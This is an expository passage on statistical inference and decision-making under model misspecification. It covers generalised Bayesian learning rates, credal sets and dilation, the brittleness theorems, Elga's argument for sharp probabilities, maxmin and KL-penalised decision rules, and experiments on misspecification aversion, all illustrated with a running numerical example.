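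Whether to discount extreme values depends on what the forecast is for. Choi and colleagues simulate data of which 80 per cent come from a standard normal distribution and 20 per cent from one ten times as wide. One candidate is the standard normal, and the other has heavy tails but is centred on 3 instead of 0. The log score can rank the second higher because of a few extreme values, although it describes the bulk of the data poorly. A score with β above 1 reduces their influence. But about 15 per cent of the values lie more than 3 from zero, and the standard normal gives this a probability of only 0.3 per cent. An insurer who chose the standard normal because it fits the middle of the data would greatly underestimate the chance of extreme losses.

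### Comparing ways to choose the rate

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested SafeBayes against three other methods on simulated linear and yes-or-no regressions:

- Holmes and Walker's method matches the information that the analyst expects to gain from an observation to the gain she would expect if the best candidate were true.
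- Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to the spread of estimates recalculated under random reweightings of the data.
- Syring and Martin resample the data many times and adjust the rate until, say, 95 per cent intervals contain the original estimate in 95 per cent of the resamples.

Syring and Martin's method came closest to nominal coverage across sample sizes and degrees of misspecification. This is unsurprising, since it is the only one of the four that directly targets coverage, and Martin also co-wrote the comparison. In some examples all four methods did well, and in others the models were too misspecified for any learning rate to correct.

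In the measurement example, the methods disagree widely. A rate of 0.25 restores 95 per cent coverage, and Lyddon and colleagues' formula gives exactly this rate. Holmes and Walker's formula gives at least 0.5, whatever the prior, so the interval would contain the right value at most about 83 per cent of the time. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) observes that the methods reflect different goals. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) adds that the rate is a correction to Bayesian inference, so the analyst should set it by an outside criterion, such as loss on test data.

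But the rate often hardly matters for prediction. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that all rates within a fixed positive range give nearly the same forecasts once the sample is moderately large, whether or not the model is correct. This is because the posterior concentrates near the same parameter value at any such rate, and that value then determines the forecast. In the running example, rates of 1 and 0.1 give different forecasts at 50 observations but nearly the same forecasts at 1,000.

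With plenty of data, an analyst therefore cannot find a best rate by comparing forecasts, because different rates give almost the same forecasts. With small samples, choosing a rate this way can improve forecasts somewhat, but the choice is erratic. When McLatchie and colleagues selected the rate by leave-one-out log score in a simple normal model, it was usually either zero or infinity. Their proof does not cover coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate.

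### Aiming the posterior at prediction

Generalised posteriors with a fixed rate collapse for the same reason as BMA, because they minimise the average of the candidates' losses. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* replaces this average with the loss of the averaged forecast. In the simplest version, the weights minimise

the mixture's total log loss on the data + the KL divergence of the weights from the prior

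For a fixed list of candidates, this has the same form as Vassend's weighting rule, with the prior as the starting weights. In the running example, the weights and the forecast approach those of stacking as data accumulate.

The method applies to adjustable parameters as well as to a list of hypotheses. In one example, the model has an adjustable mean and a variance fixed at 1, while the true distribution has mean 3.4 and variance 2. The ordinary posterior narrows around 3.4, and the forecast probability of a value above 5 approaches 0.055, although the true probability is 0.129. A predictively oriented posterior instead approaches a normal distribution over the mean, centred on 3.4 with variance 1. Averaging over this distribution adds the missing variance, so the forecast approaches 0.129.

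The paper describes the weight on a parameter value as reflecting the share of the data that this value explains best, so this spread does not represent ignorance that more data could remove. If the model is correct, one value explains all the data and the posterior narrows as usual. The paper's motivating case is the Hubble tension in cosmology, where the standard model predicts one expansion rate for the universe and measurements give another. More measurements of the same kind should not make physicists surer of the model's best-fitting parameters.

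But mixing can only widen a forecast. If the true variance were 0.5, spreading probability over different values of the mean would not improve the forecast, and the posterior would narrow around 3.4 even though the model is wrong.

The method also lacks the coherence that motivated the original formula, so when a new observation arrives, the analyst has to recompute the posterior from the full data set instead of updating the old one. The posterior generally has no explicit formula, so the paper develops a sampling algorithm to approximate it.

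### What the altered weights mean

It is unclear whether a posterior obtained by minimising a loss still expresses belief. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) holds that it does if the analyst has calibrated the loss against the prior, in which case she must be prepared to offer bets at her posterior odds. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) instead classes these posteriors as decision rules, and recovers belief updating only when the loss is log loss.

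The second view seems to fit better when every candidate is false, because a bet on which of them is true would never pay out at any odds, including the capped odds of 7.4 to 1.

Weakening the update also makes the prior matter more. In the running example, a rate of 0 gives the equal-weight mixture's forecast of 0.44, and any reduction in the rate moves the forecast towards that figure. With 20 observations, a rate of 0.6 happens to give 0.054, which is nearly right, but a rate of 0.1 gives 0.096, which is too high. A low rate is therefore safe only if the prior's own forecast is tolerable.

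None of these methods adds a candidate. If the true mean were 10, a cap of 20 would still put the odds of mean 8 against mean 7 at e^50 to 1, because 8, though also wrong, fits the data much better than 7. Grünwald and van Ommen say in their supplementary material that neither SafeBayes nor generalised Bayes can solve some problems of misspecification.

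## Sets of probabilities: giving bounds instead of one average

Each method so far produces a single forecast. In the running example, with plenty of data, these forecasts range from BMA's 0.023 to stacking's 0.074, and the analyst cannot tell from either figure how far off it might be. She could instead keep several distributions and report the range of their forecasts.

The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set of distributions a *credal set*. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have one precise opinion. Formal definitions usually require the set to contain every mixture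 of its members. This does not change the bounds, because the probability a mixture gives an event lies between the smallest and largest that its parts give it.

Levi and the statistician Peter Walley held that thin evidence often doesn't support any precise probability. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why the chance that toothpaste comes next should be 54 per cent rather than 18 or 91. Levi distinguished having no precise probability from not knowing what one believes, since a person may see clearly that any exact figure would be arbitrary.

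Credal sets can also represent a common pattern of choices that no single probability can. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. With a credal set, red has probability 1/3 and blue has anything from 0 to 2/3. In both cases, people choose the bet whose chances they know.

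### What a set of candidates leaves out

The simplest credal set for the running example consists of the candidates themselves. The candidates with means 3 and 4 give bounds of 0.023 and 0.159 on the chance of exceeding 5, and the true chance, 0.055, lies between them. Including all eight candidates widens the bounds to nearly 0 and nearly 1.

Such a set covers only doubt about which candidate is right, not the possibility that all of them are wrong, because every distribution in it is a candidate or a mixture of candidates. On some questions, the truth lies outside even the widest bounds. For instance, the true probability that the next value falls between 2.4 and 4.4 is 0.683, but the highest probability under any candidate is 0.645, so no mixture can exceed that either.

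To cover the second kind of doubt, the set has to include distributions that are not on the list. The standard way to do this is *epsilon-contamination*. The analyst starts with one distribution, keeps a share 1 − ε of its probability, and lets the remaining share ε go to any distribution at all. For any event that is neither certain nor impossible,

lower probability = (1 − ε) × the original probability

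upper probability = (1 − ε) × the original probability + ε

Contaminating BMA's long-run answer of 0.023 with ε = 0.1 gives bounds of about 0.02 and 0.12. Earlier, a catch-all hypothesis with a current weight of 0.1 and unknown predictions gave the same range.

| Set | Chance that the next value exceeds 5 | Chance that it falls between 2.4 and 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.055 | 0.683 |
| Means 3 and 4 | 0.023 to 0.159 | 0.601 to 0.645 |
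| All eight candidates | 0.00003 to 0.999 | 0.0002 to 0.645 |
| BMA contaminated by 0.1 | 0.020 to 0.120 | 0.580 to 0.680 |
| BMA contaminated by 0.2 | 0.018 to 0.218 | 0.516 to 0.716 |

The width of the bounds comes from the analyst's choice of set. Every row uses the same data, but the gap between the lower and upper probabilities of exceeding 5 varies from 0.1 to nearly 1.

Contamination by 0.1 also narrowly misses the truth on the second question. Such misses occur partly because contamination can add probability anywhere but can take away at most a tenth of what the original distribution gave an event. A set defined by *total variation* distance doesn't have this restriction. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The true distribution is 0.159 from the mean-3 candidate, so the set of all distributions within 0.16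 of that candidate contains the truth. The set's bounds on the chance of exceeding 5 are 0 and 0.18.

### Defending a choice of set

Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, contaminate both the prior and the likelihood of a regression model and suggest how to choose the contamination shares. For the likelihood, an analyst who knows the data well enough can use an upper limit on the fraction of observations she expects to be corrupted or to come from a different population. If she has held-out data, she can use the smallest share at which her prediction intervals cover the held-out data at the intended rate. Otherwise, Caprio and colleagues recommend showing results for a range of plausible shares.

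The last suggestion works well when a decision depends on a threshold, which is 0.04 for the precaution in the running example. Starting from BMA's 0.023, the upper bound passes the threshold once ε is more than about 0.018. The analyst therefore only has to decide whether she trusts BMA's forecast enough to leave less than 2 per cent for everything else, not whether ε should be 0.1 or 0.2. If all her candidates are false, she probably does not trust it that much. When the bounds lie on both sides of the threshold, she also needs a decision rule, which is a separate problem.

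### Updating the whole set

When data arrive, analysts usually update every member of the set by Bayes' rule and collect the results. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, describes this for a set of priors, the traditional subject of robust Bayesian analysis. There, an analyst who doubts her prior works out how much her conclusions would change under other priors.

Suppose she starts with equal weights on the eight candidates and leaves a share of the prior free to go to any of them. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2020) gives exact formulas for the bounds on the posterior. They show that a candidate's posterior is highest when it gets the whole free share. The table applies this to the chance of exceeding 5.

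| Observations (averaging 3.4) | 10 per cent of the prior is free | 92 per cent of the prior is free |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.032 to 0.050 | 0.023 to 0.149 |
| 50 | 0.023 to 0.024 | 0.023 to 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

After 100 observations the bounds have converged to 0.023, even when the analyst fixed only 8 per cent of her prior. Every prior in the set leads to the same wrong answer because none of the candidates is true. A forecast can therefore pass a thorough check of its prior and still be less than half the true value.

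If the set contained every possible prior, the bounds would stay at nearly 0 and nearly 1 however much data the analyst collected. For each candidate, the set would include a prior that assigned it probability 1, and Bayes' rule cannot change a probability of 1. To learn anything, the analyst has to exclude such priors from the set.

### Learning that widens the bounds

Updating a set of probabilities can also make a forecast less precise no matter what the data turn out to be. This effect is called *dilation*, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman first studied it systematically in 1993.

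Suppose someone knows that each of two coin tosses has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, but doesn't know whether or how the tosses are connected. A hidden mechanism might make the second toss always match the first or always differ from it, or the tosses might be independent. The chance that both land heads, b, could then be anything from 0 to 0.5.

- If the first toss lands heads, the chance that the second does is b ÷ 0.5, which could be anything from 0 to 1.
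- If the first toss lands tails, the chance that the second lands heads is (0.5 − b) ÷ 0.5, which could also be anything from 0 to 1.

Before the first toss, the person puts the probability that the second coin lands heads at exactly 0.5. After seeing the first toss, the person can only bound that probability between 0 and 1, whichever way the first coin landed. Critics regard this dilation as a serious fault, partly because the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information is worth having. But a person who expects dilation might pay not to see the first toss.

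Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, reply that dilation occurs only when the evidence leaves open some connection between the two events. If the person knows that the tosses are independent, b is exactly 0.25 and the chance stays at 0.5. They argue that the most striking examples in the literature describe the events as independent but use a set of probabilities that allows them to be connected.

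The wider bounds in the coin example seem reasonable, because the original 0.5 didn't show how little the person knew about the mechanism. Before the first toss, every member of the set gave a 0.5 probability of heads on the second toss, but under different assumptions, such as that the second toss copies the first or that it reverses it. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second rises to 1 under copying and falls to 0 under reversal.

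Others have tried to avoid dilation. The philosopher Henry Kyburg always used the most precise estimate available, which conflicts with Bayesian updating. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider whether it would help to change the updating rule or restrict which sets count as reasonable. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, point out that there is no single operation for updating a credal set, and that rival rules can differ in whether they produce dilation.

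### The brittleness theorems

A set of priors over the candidates gives bounds that are too narrow. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) proves that trying to correct this by including distributions close to each candidate, then updating everything, can go badly wrong.

They begin with an ordinary Bayesian model, which is a family of distributions and a prior over them. They then let each distribution move by a small amount in total variation, and consider every prior that could result. However small the permitted movement is, if the measurements are fine enough, the bounds on the posterior estimate span at least the whole range of values that the original model and prior allowed. This requires only a weak condition, and holds for any quantity of interest, any number of observations and any observed values. Two analysts with almost identical models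 and the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

The running example shows how this happens. Suppose the analyst records values to three decimal places and one of them is 3.412. Someone alters the candidates with means from 1 to 7, but not the mean-8 candidate, so that they give that value zero probability. This moves no candidate by more than 0.0004. But now only the mean-8 candidate could have produced the data, so it gets all the weight, and the forecast chance of exceeding 5 becomes 0.999. If the mean-1 candidate were the only one left unaltered instead, the forecast would be 0.00003.

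A second theorem concerns priors that the analyst specifies only in part. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) considers an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. The analyst states her exact beliefs about its average, its average square and so on up to some power k, and leaves everything else open. As measurements become finer, the bounds on her posterior estimate of the average approach 0 and 1, however large k is and however many observations she has. But the results suggest that, at any fixed measurement precision, specifying enough of these averages would keep the bounds from becoming this wide.

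Owhadi and colleagues connect brittleness with the ability to learn. If every distribution in the set gave the data the same probability, the posterior would be stable, but only because it would equal the prior. In one of their examples, the upper bound on a probability is 0.5 before any data arrive. If the distributions' probabilities for the data may differ from a reference value by a factor of 2 in either direction, the upper bound rises to 0.8 after the data arrive, and a factor of 10 raises it to 0.99. If the factor applies to each observation separately, small differences build up, and a factor of 1.1 gives an upper bound of 0.98 after twenty observations.

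### Which models count as close

Nobody would seriously propose a candidate with a hole exactly where an observation fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst cases always depend on the data in robust Bayesian analysis, so anyone who rejects their examples for that reason would have to reject the whole method. They accept that worst-case bounds for one data set are only one way to measure robustness. Another is to measure how often two priors would lead to very different conclusions across the data sets that might arise.

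Sprungk argues more specifically that the theorems depend on how one measures closeness. Total variation compares what two models predict over all possible data, and a tiny hole hardly affects that. Sprungk instead compares the models' log-likelihoods at the data actually observed, averaged over the prior. By this measure the altered candidates are infinitely far from the originals, because they now give 3.412 zero probability. Models that are close by this measure also have close posteriors, so Sprungk sees no contradiction between his stability results and the brittleness theorems.

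He also gives a limit on the effect of changing the prior:

total variation between the posteriors ≤ (2 ÷ Z) × total variation between the priors

Here Z is the average likelihood under the original prior, scaled so that the best-fitting hypothesis has likelihood 1. With eight equally weighted candidates, Z is at least 1/8, so the posterior can move at most 16 times as far as the prior, however much data there is. With a continuous parameter, Z usually shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, which weakens the limit. Sprungk confirms that posteriors do become more sensitive to small changes in the prior or the likelihood as the data become more informative.

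Owhadi and colleagues considered KL divergence as a stricter measure of closeness, but they object that nobody can test it with discrete data and that earlier work suggests the posterior would still become infinitely sensitive as observations accumulate. They are more hopeful about coarser models and measurements. If the analyst rounded her data to whole numbers, removing the value 3 would move the mean-3 candidate by 0.38, which is a large change. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior similarly conditions on data near those observed.

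Sprungk's reply seems right for an analyst who has settled on her likelihoods and worries about small errors in them. It helps less when the truth may be something she has not thought of, because she then cannot say how probable her data were under it. She can avoid the brittleness by updating first and contaminating the forecast afterwards, as in the first table, but then more data will not reduce her ε unless she revises it by some other means, such as a predictive check.

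### Two bets against imprecise probabilities

Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person would never have imprecise probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on them. His argument uses two bets on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone who cares only about money hears about both bets in advance. She decides whether to take Bet A, then immediately decides whether to take Bet B, without learning anything about H in between.

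| | If H is true | If H is false | Worth taking when the chance of H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | below 0.6 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | above 0.4 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | anything |

Anyone with a single probability for H will want at least one of the bets, because Bet A is favorable if that probability is below 0.6 and Bet B is favorable if it is above 0.4. But if someone's probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of Bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. It seems she may reasonably decline either one, but if she declines both, she gives up a certain $5. With suitable stakes, the same problem arises for any event whose lower and upper probabilities differ.

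Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. The bettor could act as if her probability were the midpoint, 0.45, but then she would value a ticket worth $100 if H is true at exactly $45, which is as precise as the probability she refused to state. Or declining Bet A could narrow her probabilities to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that she would accept Bet B. But a rule that lets her actions change her probabilities in this way would also make her more confident of rain when she put on a raincoat.

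She might instead keep her probabilities and treat declining Bet A as a commitment to accept Bet B. Elga objects that Bet B has the same payoffs whether or not she was offered Bet A. He argues that if she cares only about money, the earlier offer cannot affect what it is rational for her to do now.

### Replies to the argument

Levi accepted the conclusion that Elga finds absurd. He held that a person with imprecise probabilities need not use the same distribution in two separate decisions, so declining both bets can be rational. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established the principle about sequences of choices that his case depends on. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Pedersen and Wheeler add that Elga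 treats a series of choices as one choice between complete plans, which is harmless for single probabilities but not for sets.

Another reply led Elga to correct his paper in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). He credits Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, and earlier correspondence with Seidenfeld, for showing that one existing rule escapes his criticisms. The rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. A person who follows it knows that if she declines Bet A, she will also decline Bet B, whose lowest expected value is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. If she accepts Bet A, she will then accept Bet B to secure the $5. So she accepts both.

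Elga notes that this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. In the example of the two coin tosses, suppose a person is offered a bet that wins $15 if the second toss lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails. Before the first toss, the bet has an expected value of $2.50. After seeing the first toss, she would decline the bet because its lowest expected value would be −$10. If she can foresee this, the rule requires her to pay up to $2.50 to keep the first result hidden.

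The dispute also matters outside decision theory. Some people argue that possibilities nobody has thought of make our probabilities so imprecise that an impartial altruist cannot justify preferring any action to another. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, sets this worry aside on the ground that Elga is right.

Even if Elga is right that probabilities should be sharp, his conclusion gives little help to an analyst with eight false candidates, because he says explicitly that the same evidence may permit several different sharp probabilities. She could adopt either BMA's 0.023 or stacking's 0.074 and satisfy him, although her threshold of 0.04 lies between them. She could bet using a single number and still publish bounds, so that other people can see how much her answer depends on the distributions she was willing to consider.

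## Choosing an action when the whole set is distrusted

When the bounds on a probability lie on both sides of the threshold for a decision, the analyst needs a rule for acting on the whole set. The usual one is the rule that escaped Elga's criticisms, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. The statistician Abraham Wald applied it to sets of models in 1950, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it an axiomatic basis in 1989. Economists call it *maxmin expected utility*:

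value of an act = the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it

Suppose the analyst in the running example can take a bet that pays her 1 if the next value is at most 5 and costs her 10 if it exceeds 5. If the chance of exceeding 5 is p, the bet is worth 1 − 11p on average, so she should take it when p is below 1/11, or about 0.091.

| Basis for the decision | Chance of exceeding 5 | Value of the bet |
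|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.055 | 0.40 |
| BMA with plenty of data | 0.023 | 0.75 |
| Stacking | 0.074 | 0.18 |
| Worst case over means 3 and 4 | 0.159 | −0.75 |
| Worst case over all eight candidates | 0.999 | −9.99 |

An analyst who uses the stacked forecast accepts the bet. One who uses the worst case over means 3 and 4 refuses it, giving up 0.40 on average. The refusal does not depend on how well mean 4 has predicted, so mean 4 counts fully as long as it stays in the set, even when the odds against it are 22,000 to 1.

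Gilboa and Schmeidler's version can be less extreme than Wald's because its set may contain priors over the candidates instead of the candidates themselves. If the analyst lets the weight on mean 4 be anything up to one half, the chance in the worst case is 0.091 and the bet roughly breaks even.

### Why the worst case still trusts the list

Maxmin offers no protection when every candidate is wrong in the same direction. Here, all eight candidates overstate the chance that the next value falls outside the range from 2.4 to 4.4. A second bet pays 2 if the value falls outside that range and loses 1 if it falls inside. The candidate with mean 3 gives the lowest chance of a value outside the range, 0.355, so the bet's lowest expected value across the candidates is 0.065. Someone following the maxmin rule would therefore take the bet. The true chance is only 0.317, and the bet loses 0.048 on average.

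In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) make this idea of trust precise. They call a person *misspecification neutral* if she follows the candidates whenever they agree, meaning that she ranks one act at least as high as another when every candidate gives the first at least as high an expected utility. They prove that, within the family of rules they study, a person is misspecification neutral exactly when she uses the maxmin rule over her candidates.

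### An adversary who pays for distance

Their own criterion adds distributions that are not on the list. One can picture an adversary who chooses the distribution that will generate the outcome. The adversary may choose any distribution at all, but has to compensate the analyst for choosing one far from every candidate:

value of an act = the minimum, over all distributions p, of (the act's expected utility under p + the distance from p to the nearest candidate)

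The first term is the payoff the analyst expects from the act if p is the true distribution. The second is the penalty, which is zero if p is one of the candidates and positive otherwise. A distribution under which the act does badly lowers the act's value more if it is close to a candidate than if it is far away. If the penalty is infinite for every distribution outside the candidate set, the adversary has to choose a candidate and the criterion becomes maxmin.

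Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the candidates *structured* models because people have substantive reasons for proposing them. A government choosing a climate policy, for instance, has climate models built on physics and data. The other distributions are *unstructured*. Nobody proposes them as theories, and they serve only as a "protective belt" around the structured models.

The axioms concern two rankings of acts. One contains only the comparisons that the analyst could defend to other people using her models, so it may leave some pairs of acts unranked. The other governs her choices and has to rank every pair. The main requirements are:

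- *Consistency*: if she can defend ranking one act at least as high as another, her choices follow that ranking.
- *Caution*: if she cannot defend ranking an uncertain act at least as high as a sure outcome, she treats the sure outcome as at least as good.
- *Coherence*: an act is never worth more to her than its expected utility under any candidate or mixture of candidates, and no other distribution sets such a limit. Two acts that every candidate regards as almost certain to have the same result rank equally.
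- *Weak certainty independence*: suppose she compares two acts after mixing each with the same sure outcome. Replacing that outcome with a different sure one, in the same proportion, does not change the ranking.

Further axioms keep the decision maker's rankings consistent when the list of candidate hypotheses changes. The criterion describes her choices exactly when they meet these requirements and some technical conditions. Once her utilities are fixed, the distance is also uniquely determined.

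The last requirement is deliberately weak. A stronger and more familiar version also lets the proportions vary, which implies that a bet is worth taking at full stakes exactly when it is worth taking at a fifth of the stakes. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone in their framework who accepts the stronger version must use maxmin. So a person who distrusts her whole list must let the size of the stakes affect which bets she accepts.

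### One candidate and a KL penalty

The criterion is easiest to calculate when the penalty is b times the KL divergence of p from the candidate, where b is positive. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent studied this form earlier. It can also be applied to reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs.

With a single candidate q, the adversary minimises

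expected utility under p + b × KL divergence of p from q

To solve this, let u be the utility of an outcome and let Z be the expected value of e^(−u/b) under q. Define a new distribution p\* by multiplying each outcome's probability under q by e^(−u/b) and dividing by Z. Taking logarithms gives

u = −b ln Z − b ln(p\* ÷ q)

Substituting this for u in the quantity to be minimised turns it into

−b ln Z + b × KL divergence of p from p\*

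The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero when p equals p\* and positive otherwise. The adversary therefore chooses p\*, and the value of the act is

−b × ln(the expected value of e^(−u/b) under the candidate)

The distribution p\* has the same form as the generalised posterior described earlier, with the candidate as the prior, the analyst's utility as the loss and 1/b as the learning rate. It gives more probability than the candidate does to the outcomes that are worst for her.

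When b is large, e^(−u/b) is close to 1 − u/b, and the formula gives approximately the ordinary expected utility. A better approximation subtracts the utility's variance, divided by 2b, so the analyst behaves as if she disliked variance. As b approaches zero, the worst outcome with positive probability under the candidate dominates the expected value inside the logarithm, and the value of the act approaches the utility of that outcome, however unlikely it is.

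The table applies the formula to the first bet, starting from the mean-3 candidate.

| b | Chance of exceeding 5 under the adversary's choice | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.023 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.174 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.851 | −2.8 |
| 1 | 0.999 | −6.2 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | −10 |

At b = 10, the adversary raises the chance of exceeding 5 from 0.023 to 0.065, which lowers the expected payoff to 0.28. The KL divergence is 0.027, so the penalty adds 0.27. The total is 0.55, so the analyst accepts the bet. At b = 2, the penalty per unit of divergence is so low that the adversary makes a value above 5 more likely than not, and she refuses. She switches from accepting to refusing when b falls below about 4.4.

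Multiplying the stakes by five has the same effect on her decision as dividing b by five. At b = 10 she therefore accepts the original bet but refuses one that pays 5 and costs 50. This pair of choices violates the stronger independence axiom.

With several candidates, the analyst calculates this value for each and takes the lowest. She would accept the second bet under maxmin over all eight candidates, but b = 10 gives −0.035, so she correctly refuses. If the list contains means 3 and 4, she refuses the first bet at every b, because the penalised value cannot exceed the maxmin value of −0.75.

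### The cost of caution

The penalised rule can lead to the wrong choice even when the analyst has the right model. If she starts from the true distribution, the first bet has a penalised value of −0.04 at b = 10, so she refuses a bet that would earn her 0.40 on average. She would accept it if she started from the mean-3 candidate, because that candidate underestimates the danger, which happens to offset her caution.

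Adding the true distribution to a list that contains only mean 3 would therefore make her decision worse. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) prove in an earlier version of their paper that a longer list can never raise the value of the best available act if the penalty stays fixed. They acknowledge that a fixed penalty is a substantial assumption. A longer list might give the analyst less reason to fear that she has missed the truth, which could justify a larger b.

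The data do not determine b, which reflects the analyst's attitude towards being wrong. One could choose b by estimating how far the truth is likely to be from the candidate. The true distribution has a KL divergence of 0.08 from the mean-3 candidate, and the adversary moves that far when b is about 6.9. The analyst would accept the first bet at this value. But she does not know the true divergence, and the same b implies a different distance for each act she considers.

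The decision depends on the choice of distance too. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider a penalty based on the squared differences between the two distributions' probabilities, each divided by the candidate's probability. For modest gambles, this gives exactly the expected utility minus the variance divided by 2b. At b = 2, she accepts the first bet because it is worth 0.08 under this penalty, compared with −2.8 under the KL penalty.

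Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that allowing too many ways for a model to be wrong may leave little of value to say about the decision. The lower rows of the table illustrate this, since at b = 1 the answer depends almost entirely on the size of the worst loss.

Someone who finds the lowest value too pessimistic can drop the caution axiom and, for example, average the candidates' penalised values using a prior. If the prior is stacking's weights, 0.62 on mean 3 and 0.38 on mean 4, the first bet is worth −0.33 at b = 10 and 0.14 at b = 100.

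Since every candidate may be false, this version needs a different interpretation of the prior. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret a candidate's prior as the probability that it is the closest on the list to the true distribution. Barring ties, exactly one candidate is closest, so these probabilities can add up to 1. On this reading, BMA correctly puts almost all the probability on mean 3 in the running example, and the mistake is using that candidate's forecast without allowing for its distance from the truth. The interpretation still requires a true distribution to exist.

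### Whether people fear misspecification separately

Aydogan, Berger and colleagues tested in *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023) whether people distinguish uncertainty about which model is right from the possibility that none is. In their main experiment, 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan bet on the colour of a card from a deck of red and black cards. Each student chose a colour and won €20 if the card matched. The decks came from piles that the students knew different amounts about:

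- *Risk*: half the decks in the pile are 25 per cent black and half are 75 per cent black.
- *Model ambiguity*: every deck is one of these two kinds, in unknown proportions.
- *Model misspecification*: at least half the decks are of these two kinds, in unknown proportions, and the others may have some different composition.

A second version used decks that were entirely red or entirely black. Since the students picked the colour themselves and had no reason to favour either, expected utility theory predicts they would value all the bets equally. The researchers found each student's price for a bet by offering twelve choices between the bet and a sure amount.

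The students gave up an average of 8.4 per cent of the expected payoff to avoid model ambiguity, and a further 5.3 per cent to avoid misspecification. The second effect was statistically weaker. It was €0.50 with the single-colour decks and €0.37 with the mixed ones, and the €0.37 was significant only at the 10 per cent level. About 20 per cent of the students' choice patterns fitted expected utility theory, while 72 per cent showed a distinct reaction to ambiguity, misspecification or both.

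Two further experiments checked whether the students were simply confused or influenced by seeing the bets side by side. One used 84 professionals at a congress of actuaries, with prizes of €200 and one participant in ten paid. The other took place online with 740 students, each of whom saw only one of the three kinds of pile. The combined premium for avoiding both ambiguity and misspecification was 13.1 per cent among the actuaries and 11.2 per cent online, compared with 10.5 per cent in the main experiment. (This last figure is lower than the sum of the two separate premiums because some answers are missing from each average.)

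These results support treating fear of misspecification as a separate attitude, at least as a description of behaviour. But the experiment is a mild test, because the participants knew that the unlisted decks also contained only red and black cards and so could have imagined every possible composition. Someone whose models of the economy are all wrong cannot list every alternative.

### Games in which the players distrust their models

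In a game, a player is uncertain about what the others will do, and her own choices affect what she learns about them. A *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept from the 1980s and 1990s, is a stable pattern of play in which everyone acts on beliefs that their own observations never contradict. The beliefs can still be false, as they were for the tribe that prayed every morning.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends self-confirming equilibrium to players who doubt all their beliefs. Each player has a set of conjectures about how the others behave and evaluates her actions with a penalised criterion like the one above. A pattern of play is an equilibrium if every action a player uses is best by this criterion for some set of conjectures that her feedback cannot rule out.

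Earlier equilibrium concepts cover only part of this problem. In Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, players settle on whichever of their wrong models has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, but they do not suspect that all the models are wrong. In smooth self-confirming equilibrium, players dislike not knowing which conjecture is right but trust that one of them is correct.

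Formenti's main result is that a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise need not be self-confirming if they fear misspecification. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given what the others actually do, and a player randomises only between actions with equal expected payoffs. Suppose one action always yields 5, while another yields 10 or 0 depending on an opponent who plays each of two moves half the time, so both yield 5 on average. At b = 10, the penalised value of the second action is 3.8, so a player who has learned the opponent's frequencies but does not fully trust them will no longer randomise between the two actions.

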